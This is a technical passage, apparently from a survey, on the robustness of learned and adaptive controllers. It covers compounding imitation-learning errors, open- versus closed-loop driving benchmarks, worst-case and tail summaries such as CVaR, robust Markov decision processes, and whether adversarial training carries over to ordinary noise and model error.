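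A disturbance of the same size at 16.1 radians per second caused instability much sooner. At that frequency the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the oscillation. Even a constant disturbance eventually destabilized the loop. Filtering makes the disturbance smaller and the drift slower, which delays the instability but does not prevent it. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on plants with unmodelled dynamics.

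In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström argued that they had missed part of the problem. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one parameter, so a controller that adjusts two can drift along a curve of equally good pairs. A slow, sufficiently large oscillation in the command would determine both. Where designers cannot choose the command, he suggested adding small test signals or switching adaptation off when the data are poor, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer commands help, but warned that even then the tolerable model error may be extremely small.

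Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) later dealt with the drift more directly in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* by keeping the adapted parameter within fixed limits. They proved that all signals then stay bounded, though possibly large, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the plant of Rohrs and colleagues. The loop has to be stable when the parameter is stuck at its limit, so the designer still needs to know something about the unmodelled dynamics.

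*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the models behind adaptive controllers are approximations that may hold only near one operating point. The controllers therefore have to adapt to unknown parameters and also tolerate dynamics missing from the model. They still have to tolerate missing dynamics when the model is a neural network. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that its adaptive controller remains stable as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. A larger network may reduce the unmodelled part by fitting the plant better, but it can also react more steeply to small changes in its input, which lowers the threshold, so a closer fit to the data may not make the controller more robust.

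This danger applies to learned controllers that keep adjusting their parameters in use, not to frozen policies, whose gains cannot drift this way. A short trial would miss it, because the controller in that run appeared to work during the first minutes if judged only by its output.

### Shift that the controller causes

Gahlawat and colleagues list several sources of distribution shift. The simulator may differ from the real plant, or episodes may start from different states than in training. The policy in use may also differ from the one that generated the training data, as when an imitator of a skilled pole balancer lets the pole lean further than the expert did. This last kind of shift occurs even if the plant and its surroundings stay the same.

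How much harm this does depends on what the loop does with an error once it exists. Let e(t) be the distance between the learned policy's path and the expert's, and suppose that the policy adds a fresh error of 0.01 at each step while the loop multiplies the existing error by a:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 0.01, with e(0) = 0

With a = 0.9, old errors fade and the total never reaches 0.1. With a = 1, the total grows steadily to 0.5 after 50 steps. With a = 1.1, it reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps and almost 1,400 after 100.

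The fresh error is rarely constant, however. A policy is usually less accurate in states far from its training data. Suppose its error per step is 0.01 on the expert's path and rises by 0.2 for each unit of distance from it. In the loop with a = 0.9, the equation then becomes

e(t+1) = 0.9·e(t) + 0.01 + 0.2·e(t) = 1.1·e(t) + 0.01

The policy's growing inaccuracy has turned a loop in which errors fade into one in which they explode.

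Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage for policies that imitate an expert. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured on states that the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 for each. Then

total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + T²·ε

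One factor of T arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, so the probability of making one is at most T·ε. The other arises because a single mistake can put the plant in unfamiliar states, where the policy may incur the full cost at every remaining step. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the policy differs from the expert on 0.1 steps per run on average if someone keeps returning it to the expert's path. When the policy runs alone, the bound on its extra cost is 100, and doubling the run's length raises it to 400. This worst-case bound cannot be improved in general, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

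Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). A policy first learns from the expert's runs. It then controls the plant while the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. These examples are added to the data, the policy is retrained on the full set, and the cycle repeats. The policy thus learns to recover from the situations its own mistakes produce.

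If the error rate on the policy's own states is ε, the bound becomes u·T·ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound is linear in T. When no expert could recover, as when a car has driven off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The two bounds also use different error rates, and the rate on the policy's own states may be higher because those states are often harder. Collecting the data is also difficult in safety-critical systems, because a half-trained policy has to control either the plant or a simulator good enough to replace it.

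These bounds count every action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, which makes sense for a choice between left and right but not for a steering angle. Steering 2.01 degrees where the expert steers 2 counts as a mistake, so ε is close to 1 even for an excellent imitation, and the resulting bound of about T² exceeds the largest possible cost.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the difference instead and found that things can be much worse. They constructed a family of problems in which the error on the expert's states can be made small, of order ε, while the extra cost in use is at least of order

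min(1.05^H · ε, cap)

where H is the number of steps and the cap depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The plants in these problems are not difficult ones. They are stable both by themselves and under the expert's control, so the effects of a single push die out quickly.

The theorem assumes that the learner isn't given the plant's equations and has only recordings of the expert, with no chance to test actions on the plant. The expert and the learned policy are both smooth. The expert is also deterministic, while the learned policy depends only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions has the same distribution in every state. Under these conditions the bound holds for every learning algorithm, including those given the cost function. It concerns the worst problem in the family, so it doesn't imply that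 a particular robot will fail.

The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own plant but would destabilize the other, and the recordings are not enough to tell which plant is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants but would imitate the experts poorly. A learner that imitates well therefore destabilizes at least one plant, where small errors grow exponentially. In simulations of such a plant, taking random actions or no action produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy that Simchowitz and colleagues tried.

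Dropping an assumption can prevent the exponential growth in error. One way is action chunking, in which the policy picks several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations. In the simulations, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error. Giving up feedback for a few steps helps here because the plant is stable without feedback and the learned feedback destabilizes it. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, also did better than plain imitation. Plain imitation avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states, even on an unstable plant that the expert keeps stable. Without such a spread, every method that learns from recordings alone can fail on an unstable plant, whatever kind of policy it uses.

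### Recorded data and closed-loop trials

A test on recorded data puts the policy back on the expert's path before each decision, so it measures the 0.01 but not the factor a. The loops with a = 0.9 and a = 1.1 would get the same score, although after 50 steps the second is more than 100 times as far off course as the first.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Open-loop scoring compares a plan with a recording, so it penalizes good alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. It also usually doesn't account for other road users' reactions or traffic violations. Closed-loop scores depend on details of the simulator and of the low-level controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking, which don't affect open-loop scores.

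Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop measures using published results for driving systems. The open-loop measure in the table below is the displacement error, the distance between the path a system proposes and the one in the recording. The closed-loop measure is the driving score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light.

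| System | Displacement error (lower is better) | Driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 |

UniAD stays closest to the recorded paths but has the second-lowest driving score. VAD and Hydra-NeXt have almost the same displacement error, yet their driving scores differ by more than 26 points. Displacement error identifies the worst system, TCP, but is of little use for choosing among the others. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or traffic, matched the best displacement errors of its time on a standard dataset.

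Better open-loop measures exist. NAVSIM, another benchmark, checks whether a four-second plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between its combined score and the driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. The cause of this drop is unclear, because the comparison covers only eight systems, which differ in many respects. Wang and colleagues attribute it to SafeDrive's caution, since Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. This is doubtful, because the version of the driving score they used for this comparison leaves slow driving out, and two of the systems that overtook SafeDrive had made less progress than it did on NAVSIM.

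Comparing versions of a single system removes some of these differences. *iPad* (2025), which presents a driving model of that name, scored 20 snapshots from the model's training in both open and closed loop. Snapshots with smaller displacement errors tended to drive better in closed loop, but those that looked safer on the open-loop collision measures tended to drive worse. A possible reason given in the paper is that the recorded cars could not react to the model's car, as real ones would. An open-loop score may therefore be good enough to track progress on one design but still mislead a buyer who compares several.

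Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. The same Hydra-NeXt system's driving score rises from 65.9 to 73.9 if the scoring leaves out slow driving and relaxes the time limit. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that the simulated drivers around the car may also behave unrealistically. Its benchmark simulates what the tested car observes as it moves, but makes all other vehicles follow recorded paths. Their movements are therefore real, but if the tested car brakes where the recorded one did not, the car behind it will not slow down.

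## Average, worst-case and tail performance

Testing a controller in closed loop under many conditions produces one score per condition, but people comparing controllers usually want a single number. That number depends on how they combine the scores, and two reasonable methods can rank the same controllers in opposite orders.

Suppose engineers test two controllers on ten simulated plants, such as ten cars with different loads and tyres, and consider all ten equally likely. Controller A scores 100 on nine plants and 0 on the tenth. Controller B scores 80 on all of them. In the table, J(m) is a controller's average score on plant m, p(m) is the probability of that plant, and U is the uncertainty set, the plants that the engineers want to cover.

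| Summary | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ p(m)·J(m) | 90 | 80 |
| Worst case | Minimum of J(m) over all m in U | 0 | 80 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst fifth | Minimum of Σ q(m)·J(m) over distributions q with q(m) ≤ p(m)/0.2 | 50 | 80 |
| Probability of scoring at least 70 | Σ p(m) over plants with J(m) ≥ 70 | 90% | 100% |
| Distributionally robust mean | Minimum of Σ q(m)·J(m) over all distributions q in a set Q | 75 | 80 |

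CVaR is the average over a stated worst fraction of cases. The worst fifth of ten plants is two plants, on which A scores 0 and 100, so its CVaR is 50. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a formula that reaches the same result by changing the plants' weights. Each plant's probability can rise up to fivefold, so the failing plant can count for 50% instead of 10%. The formula also works when the fraction is not a whole number of plants. For the worst 15%, which is one and a half plants, A's CVaR is 33.

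The distributionally robust mean allows for error in the probabilities. In the table, Q contains every distribution that can be reached from equal weights by moving at most 15 percentage points of probability. The worst of these moves all 15 points to the failing plant, which raises that plant's probability to 25% and lowers A's mean to 75. CVaR is a distributionally robust mean with a different set Q.

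A outperforms B only on the mean here, but that depends on settings such as the required score. If the required score were 90, A would meet it on 90% of plants and B on none. The probability of meeting a requirement also ignores how badly a controller fails. A would get the same 90% in the table if it scored 69 on the tenth plant instead of 0.

J(m) is an average over episodes, so even the worst case over plants can hide rare disasters. The smooth driving policy that crashes on one trip in 1,000 averages 94.9. If it crashes at that rate on every plant, its worst case is also 94.9, higher than the safer policy's 90. Applying CVaR to individual trips reverses the ranking, because on the worst thousandth of trips the smooth policy scores 0 and the safer one still scores 90.

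### The mean and domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a policy on many randomly drawn versions of a simulator, usually with a new draw for each episode. InnoCube's training did this by varying the satellite's moments of inertia. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the policy's mean score over whatever distribution the designers chose. Such training can favor controller A over controller B, because A scores 20 points higher than B on each of nine plants and 80 points lower on only one.

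Designers rarely know the true distribution. If a fraction f of cars on the road resembles the tenth plant, A's mean is 100·(1 − f), which is below B's when f exceeds 20%. A company that has tested ten prototypes can't tell whether f is 10% or 30%.

The mean can be the right measure for a large fleet, where total harm is the number of trips times the average harm per trip. Using it this way requires setting the right penalty for each failure, which is as hard here as it was for the smooth driving policy's crashes. The mean is also a poor measure of the risk to the owner of the tenth car, whose controller fails on every trip.

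Chen and colleagues found a large gap between average performance and compliance with a safety requirement when a simulated robot arm opened a drawer. They compared a policy trained with domain randomization to one trained with SPiDR, which also randomizes the simulator but adds a penalty where models of the plant make different predictions about what will happen next. Both policies reached 99.6% on task performance, but the domain randomization policy exceeded its cost budget for joint limits in every episode, while the SPiDR policy stayed within the budget in 84% of them.

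### The worst case

A Markov decision process is a model of control in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, these probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set, and the aim is to find

the maximum over policies of the minimum over m in U of J(policy, m)

The idea dates from 1973, and Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the best-known version in 2005. Their approach uses robust value updates. Let V(x) be the best total reward that a policy can guarantee from state x. Let γ be a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then

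V(x) = max over u of min over p in U(x, u) of Σ p(x′)·[r(x, u, x′) + γ·V(x′)]

where U(x, u) contains the possible probability distributions for the next state x′ after action u. Starting from any guess for V, repeated updates converge to the right values. One of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, RFQI, uses updates of this kind to learn from a fixed dataset. Others train a second network to find harmful disturbances.

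The worst case needs no probabilities for the plants in U, but it depends on which plants U includes. If the engineers leave out the tenth plant, A's worst case rises from 0 to 100 and A becomes the better controller by this measure. If they instead add an eleventh plant that no controller could handle, both controllers score 0. Some disturbances, such as gusts that follow a bell curve, have no maximum, so the engineers have to choose a cutoff. Gahlawat and colleagues object that analyses of bounded disturbances are overly conservative because they use only the range of the disturbances and ignore how likely each value is.

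Data can make the cutoff less arbitrary. Suppose engineers estimate a plant from measurements and draw U around the estimate, using a procedure that captures the true plant 95% of the time. Whenever U contains the true plant, the policy's average score on that plant can't be lower than its worst case over U, so this bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. More data allow a smaller set and a less cautious policy. But the guarantee applies only to the plant that supplied the data, and only while that plant stays the same, so it may not hold for a car once its tyres have worn.

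### Rectangular sets

The robust value update also assumes that the worst probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action, without the choice in one state limiting the choices in another. Sets that allow this are called rectangular, because a rectangle likewise allows any combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Real uncertainty often isn't rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that a shared parameter can link the probabilities in different states. For example, the weight of a robot's load affects how it moves in every room.

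Suppose a road has a steep drop on its left for the first kilometre and on its right for the second. A steady crosswind blows from one side all day, but the engineers don't know which. The car has to slow down on the stretch where the wind pushes it towards the drop, which loses it 30 of its 100 points, and it loses nothing on the other stretch. It therefore scores 70 whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular uncertainty set allows the wind direction to differ between the two stretches, so its worst case has the wind pushing towards the drop on both, for a score of 40. If a sheltered detour scores 60, a planner that maximises this worst case will choose the detour, although the direct road would score 70 in either wind.

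If the wind could turn between the two stretches, 40 would be the right answer. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for policies without memory, if the probabilities can change at every step in response to the current state and action, the worst case over any set equals the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Rectangular sets therefore suit gusts, but they are too pessimistic about lasting properties such as a load or a weak motor.

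Worst-case performance over the commonly used rectangular sets also doesn't reflect the benefit of identifying the plant during use. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. Only the first action earns a reward on one plant, and only the second does on the other. A policy without memory can guarantee at most half the possible reward on average, by choosing at random each time. A policy with memory chooses at random once, sees the result and earns every later reward. Memory would not help if the plant could change before each choice. For rectangular sets, some policy without memory always achieves the best possible worst-case performance, so this measure can't show the advantage of a policy that uses its memory to compensate for a weak motor.

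Researchers accept these drawbacks because the alternative is hard to compute. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst-case score of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Grand-Clément proves that the exact calculation is hard, using an example where only one state gives a reward. The worst plant keeps the system away from that state for as long as possible, if possible by leading it through every other state first. Finding this plant would solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. Grand-Clément also shows that value updates give the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set is rectangular, apart from a technical condition about convexity.

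The difficulty affects training more than testing. A tester with a list of ten plants can run the controller on each and take the lowest score, without assuming the set is rectangular. On the windy road this takes two runs, one for each direction. But the result covers only the plants on the list, and a controller may fail on a plant that lies between two it handles well.

### Less conservative sets

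Limiting the total error over all actions in a state, while still treating different states independently, can reduce the pessimism. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that this typically leads to better policies when the ambiguity set comes from data. However, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. Suppose one of two routes may be blocked, but never both. If a driver always takes the same route, the worst case is that this route is blocked every time. A driver who tosses a coin gets through half the time, whichever route is blocked. Random choices can be hard to justify in practice, and Grand-Clément gives the example of choosing medical treatments.

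*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* also lists r-rectangular sets as a weaker assumption. In these sets, the transition probabilities in every state are a known mixture of a few shared distributions, and only the shared distributions are uncertain. This structure seems to describe a common physical cause well, but it doesn't make the result less pessimistic when rewards depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément shows that, in that case, every policy without memory has the same worst case on an r-rectangular set as on the larger set that treats all states and actions independently. If rewards also depend on the next state, computing the worst case is NP-hard even with a single shared distribution.

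Another approach, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the plant can depart from its nominal behavior. If calm air is the nominal condition and at most one stretch is windy, the worst case on the road with the two drops is again 70. The calculation stays manageable because it only has to track how many departures remain. However, it assumes that the controller also knows this number. A real controller sees where the car went, but often can't tell whether a sideways movement came from an unusual wind or from ordinary noise.

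Some recent theory doesn't assume rectangular sets. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* studies the long-run average reward and assumes almost nothing about the structure of the set, but notes that it is generally unclear whether any practical form of value update can compute the worst case. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that such sets are hard to work with because the updates that converge for rectangular sets don't exist for them.

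### Tail measures

CVaR lies between the mean and the worst case, and the chosen fraction λ determines where. In the ten-plant example, A's CVaR is 100·(1 − 0.1/λ) if λ is at least 0.1, and 0 otherwise. It equals the mean of 90 at λ = 1 and the worst case of 0 at λ = 0.1. The two controllers tie at λ = 0.5, and B has the higher CVaR at any smaller λ. The test results don't determine which fraction is right. CVaR also requires the same distribution over plants as the mean, and is more sensitive to errors in it. If the failing plant's true probability is 15% instead of 10%, A's mean falls by 5 points, but its CVaR for the worst fifth (λ = 0.2) falls by 25.

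In a task with many steps, CVaR can be applied to the total scores of whole runs or at every step. A tester would normally use total scores, but the resulting CVaR is difficult to optimize because the corresponding uncertainty set isn't rectangular. Applying CVaR at every step gives a rectangular problem that value updates can solve. RAMU, another method in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, builds risk measures into its value updates for both reward and cost.

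Applying CVaR to whole runs can give a very different result from applying it at each step. Suppose a run scores 0 if three unlucky events happen in a row, each with a probability of 10%, and 100 otherwise. The probability of scoring 0 is 0.1%, so the mean is 99.9. For whole runs, CVaR with λ = 0.2 multiplies that probability by five and gives 99.5. The stepwise version multiplies the probability of each event by five, so the probability of scoring 0 becomes 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the result is 87.5.

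If a single event with a probability of 0.1% caused the disaster, the stepwise result would be 99.5, although the scores would have the same distribution as before. The stepwise version thus depends on the sequence of events that leads to a disaster as well as on how often disaster occurs. Grand-Clément reports that among coherent risk measures, a standard class that includes CVaR, only the mean and the worst case avoid this inconsistency under fairly general assumptions.

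### Uncertain distributions

A distributionally robust mean doesn't require the exact distribution, but engineers still have to decide how far the true one might be from their estimate. In the ten-plant example, A and B tie if Q allows 10 percentage points of probability to move. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If every car drives 5 centimetres further left than predicted, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of position is 5 centimetres.

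The Wasserstein distance can be used to calculate a limit on the loss in performance. If the score changes by at most 2 points per centimetre, a distance of 5 centimetres can lower the mean by at most 10 points. But no such limit holds if the score drops from 100 to 0 at the kerb. If most cars pass a centimetre from the kerb, a shift of 2 centimetres can put them over it and reduce their scores to 0.

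Gahlawat and colleagues design an adaptive controller that keeps the distribution of the plant's state close to the nominal distribution. Engineers can calculate in advance a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the two. The approach covers random disturbances that have no maximum size, for which a literal worst case would be useless.

How often the plant changes also matters. Grand-Clément shows that if new transition probabilities are drawn at every step from an unknown distribution, and the uncertainty is independent between states, only the average of those probabilities matters. The problem then reduces to an ordinary robust Markov decision process. This result doesn't apply to a delivery robot's load, which is the same at every step of a trip.

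### Training for one summary and testing with another

In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues cover 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones. They average scores over the disturbances of each kind, then over the kinds in each task, then over tasks. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest of four disturbance levels, but only 5.1 points higher at the most severe.

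These are differences between averages, so they don't show how much each method improved its worst case or its tail. A method designed to give up some average performance for a better worst case could even rank lower as a result. In separate tests of each kind of change, a version of domain randomization handled changes in the plant's dynamics best among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator. That result is consistent with training for the mean, but it isn't a fair comparison with robust value updates, because RFQI, the only method in the library that uses them in their basic form, learns from fixed data.

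## Whether adversarial robustness implies robustness to ordinary variation

A controller's worst-case score over a set of conditions is a lower bound on its score in each of them, which suggests a shortcut. Adversarial robustness means keeping performance when someone chooses the perturbations to make this particular controller fail. Weather and wear don't choose their effects so carefully, so a controller that withstands an attacker should also withstand them. The argument has two premises:

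1. Every ordinary disturbance belongs to a certain set.
2. The controller meets its requirement for every disturbance in that set.

If both are true, the controller meets its requirement under ordinary disturbances. The inference is valid, so any doubt has to concern the premises.

Control engineers use arguments of this form without assuming that anyone attacks the plant. H-infinity control, a classical method, limits how strongly any disturbance can affect the output. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes H-infinity control as a game in which nature plays the adversary. In the lane example with k = 0.5, a crosswind of at most 1 centimetre per step cannot push a car that starts in the centre more than 2 centimetres away from it. The worst case is a steady wind from one side, which is ordinary weather. With k = 1.5 the limit is also 2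 centimetres, but the car gets close to it only if the wind reverses at every step. Both limits hold for any wind up to that strength, whether or not an adversary chooses it.

### Disturbances outside the set

Many adversarial tests of image networks use a norm ball, the set of all changes up to a fixed size. For example, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255. Fog changes many pixels by far more than that. A delay makes images arrive late without changing them, and a heavier load doesn't alter the image.

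Forces can also represent errors in the model of the plant, as Pinto and colleagues proposed. In simple cases, this representation is exact. For example, by Newton's second law, a cart that is heavier than its model by Δm moves like the modelled cart with an additional force of −Δm times its acceleration. A controller that withstands every force would therefore withstand a changed mass. But a real test limits how large the forces are and where they act, and a model error may correspond to a force outside those limits.

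In the lane example, the best correction strength against wind alone is k = 1, which keeps the car within 1 centimetre of the centre in any wind of up to 1 centimetre per step. But when its measurements are one step old, the same car weaves forever, even in still air. The delay has the same effect as a wind of x(t) − x(t−1), which reaches 10 centimetres per step if the car starts 10 centimetres off centre. That is ten times the limit in the analysis. With k = 0.5, the car drifts up to 2 centimetres in the wind but settles despite the delay. A designer who compared the two by their worst-case performance in wind would choose k = 1, and the car would not settle if its measurements were delayed.

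Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, let an adversary add its own action to the controller's. The controller's actions ranged from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. When the controller switches from full forward to full reverse, imitating a one-step delay would take an adversary action of 2, eight times the limit. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that such an adversary may also be unable to represent the changes in mass and friction they used as tests.

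### Attacks that miss the worst case

Most evidence for the second premise comes from searching for failures. A common method repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, point out that this gives no true worst-case guarantee, because the search may stop before it reaches the worst input. The alternative is to calculate a proven upper limit on the error over the whole set, but this takes a lot of computation for large networks, and the limit may be much higher than the true maximum.

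When a search for adversarial examples fails, a classifier can look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) re-examined several published defences for image classifiers. These defences had left the errors in place and seemed to work only because they gave the search no useful direction to follow. None of them improved accuracy on images with random noise, so a simple noise test could have revealed this.

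Learned adversaries have a similar weakness. Vinitsky and colleagues trained pairs of controllers and adversaries several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped the adversaries. Controllers did well against the adversary they had trained with and far worse against those from other runs. The paper illustrates the problem with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind in a given situation always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall when the wind stops. Controllers trained against three adversaries did much better against new ones.

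### Noise and the nearest error

Ford and colleagues found a close link between attacks and one kind of ordinary variation, random noise in images. Take an image that a network classifies correctly, and add independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Let μ be the fraction of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

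d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that only the part of the noise pointing straight at the boundary matters, and that part is itself a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If it crosses the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.23.

The noise itself is much larger, with a typical length of σ·√n, where n is the number of colour values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the length is about 39. Almost all of the noise points in directions that don't bring the image closer to an error. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 170 times smaller than the noise, even though the noise causes one only 1% of the time.

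Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula was close to correct for most of their test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, also increased the amount of noise the network could take before its error rate reached 1%, which fits the formula. In the formula, if σ stays at 0.1 and the distance to the nearest error rises from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate in noise falls from 1% to less than two in a million.

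This link comes from geometry. The argument from the two premises can't explain it, because the noise is far outside the small ball the attacker may use. One version of the geometric argument is a theorem that holds even if the boundary isn't flat. Suppose at least half of the noisy copies of an image, with σ = 0.1, are more than 0.5 away from the nearest error. Then the error rate in that noise must be below three in ten million, so in this case adversarial robustness does imply ordinary robustness. However, the theorem concerns attacks on noisy images rather than clean ones, and it requires the true distance to the nearest error. An attack that finds no error within 0.5 doesn't prove that there is none.

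Adversarial training does not improve robustness to every kind of variation. Ford and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. It improved average accuracy, and helped particularly with blur, but reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training generally helped with noise, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one adversarially trained network withstood small attacks without becoming more robust to noise.

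Image compression can also make a network much less accurate, even when nobody chose the compression to fool it. A network trained on noisy ImageNet pictures classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, which is hard to see in such images.

### When the distance gives the wrong ranking

Knowing the exact distance to the nearest error may not show which decisions are most at risk from ordinary disturbances. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) compares this distance with the probability that a realistic disturbance changes a decision, and gives two reasons why the measures can disagree.

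How often random noise changes a system's decision depends on the shape of the decision boundary as well as the distance to it. Suppose a system approves a landing only if two sensor readings are both above their limits, and each reading has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If one reading is 1 above its limit and the other is far above, noise reverses the approval 16% of the time. If both are 1 above, it does so 29% of the time. The smallest change that reverses the approval is 1 in both cases, but in the second case a drop in either reading can do it.

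The other reason is that real noise is rarely equal in all directions. If a sensor measures distance poorly but angle well, a boundary the car would cross because of a small distance error is more dangerous than an equally close one it would cross because of an angle error.

Scher and Trügler trained classifiers on two standard datasets and drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test case. They ranked the cases by the distance to the nearest error and by how likely noise was to change the prediction, and the rankings partly differed. The two measures agreed best at a noise level that depended on the classifier, not on how much noise the application would have. In a third test, a network predicted poor visibility at Graz airport in Austria from ten weather variables, and a set of alternative weather estimates showed how uncertain those variables were at each hour. Many predictions were almost certain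 to stay the same within that uncertainty, and none had more than an even chance of changing. The distance to the nearest error could not have revealed either fact. However, the sampling method needs a realistic model of the noise and becomes impractical with many inputs, as in camera images.

### Controllers that trained against an adversary

The best-known evidence that adversarial robustness carries over to ordinary variation in control comes from Pinto and colleagues. In their method, RARL, one network controls a simulated robot while a second applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet. The second network's reward is the negative of the first's. The networks take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. Training uses only one mass and one friction value.

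Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task against an adversary (RARL) and compared them with controllers trained without one. When they changed the mass or friction, the RARL controllers generally kept higher rewards. But the best RARL controllers also earned higher rewards under nominal conditions on two of the five tasks, with 5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot and 5,854 against 5,418 for a walking one. Part of their advantage when mass or friction changed may therefore come from better training overall.

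Vinitsky and colleagues did not find the same benefit from a single adversary. The table gives the change in average reward, compared with ordinary training, over a grid of masses and friction values.

| Simulated robot | One adversary | Three adversaries | Randomized mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | −7% | +73% | +125% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | −1% | +4% | −32% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0% | +2% | +6% |

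The controllers in the last column had an advantage because they trained on the same ranges of mass and friction used in the test. They still did badly on HalfCheetah, where they learned to do well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. In a separate test that changed the friction of individual body parts, a single adversary did help Hopper, nearly doubling its reward. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues got better results because they chose by hand where the adversary could push.

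Using several adversaries does not solve the problem in general. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) trained a cart-pole controller with Vinitsky and colleagues' method, using adversaries that disturbed the force on the cart. The controller performed well under random noise in that force, but less well with a pole of a different length. Varying the pole's length during training improved robustness to length. The experiment covered a single task without careful tuning, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it shows that a controller can withstand one kind of disturbance and remain sensitive to another.

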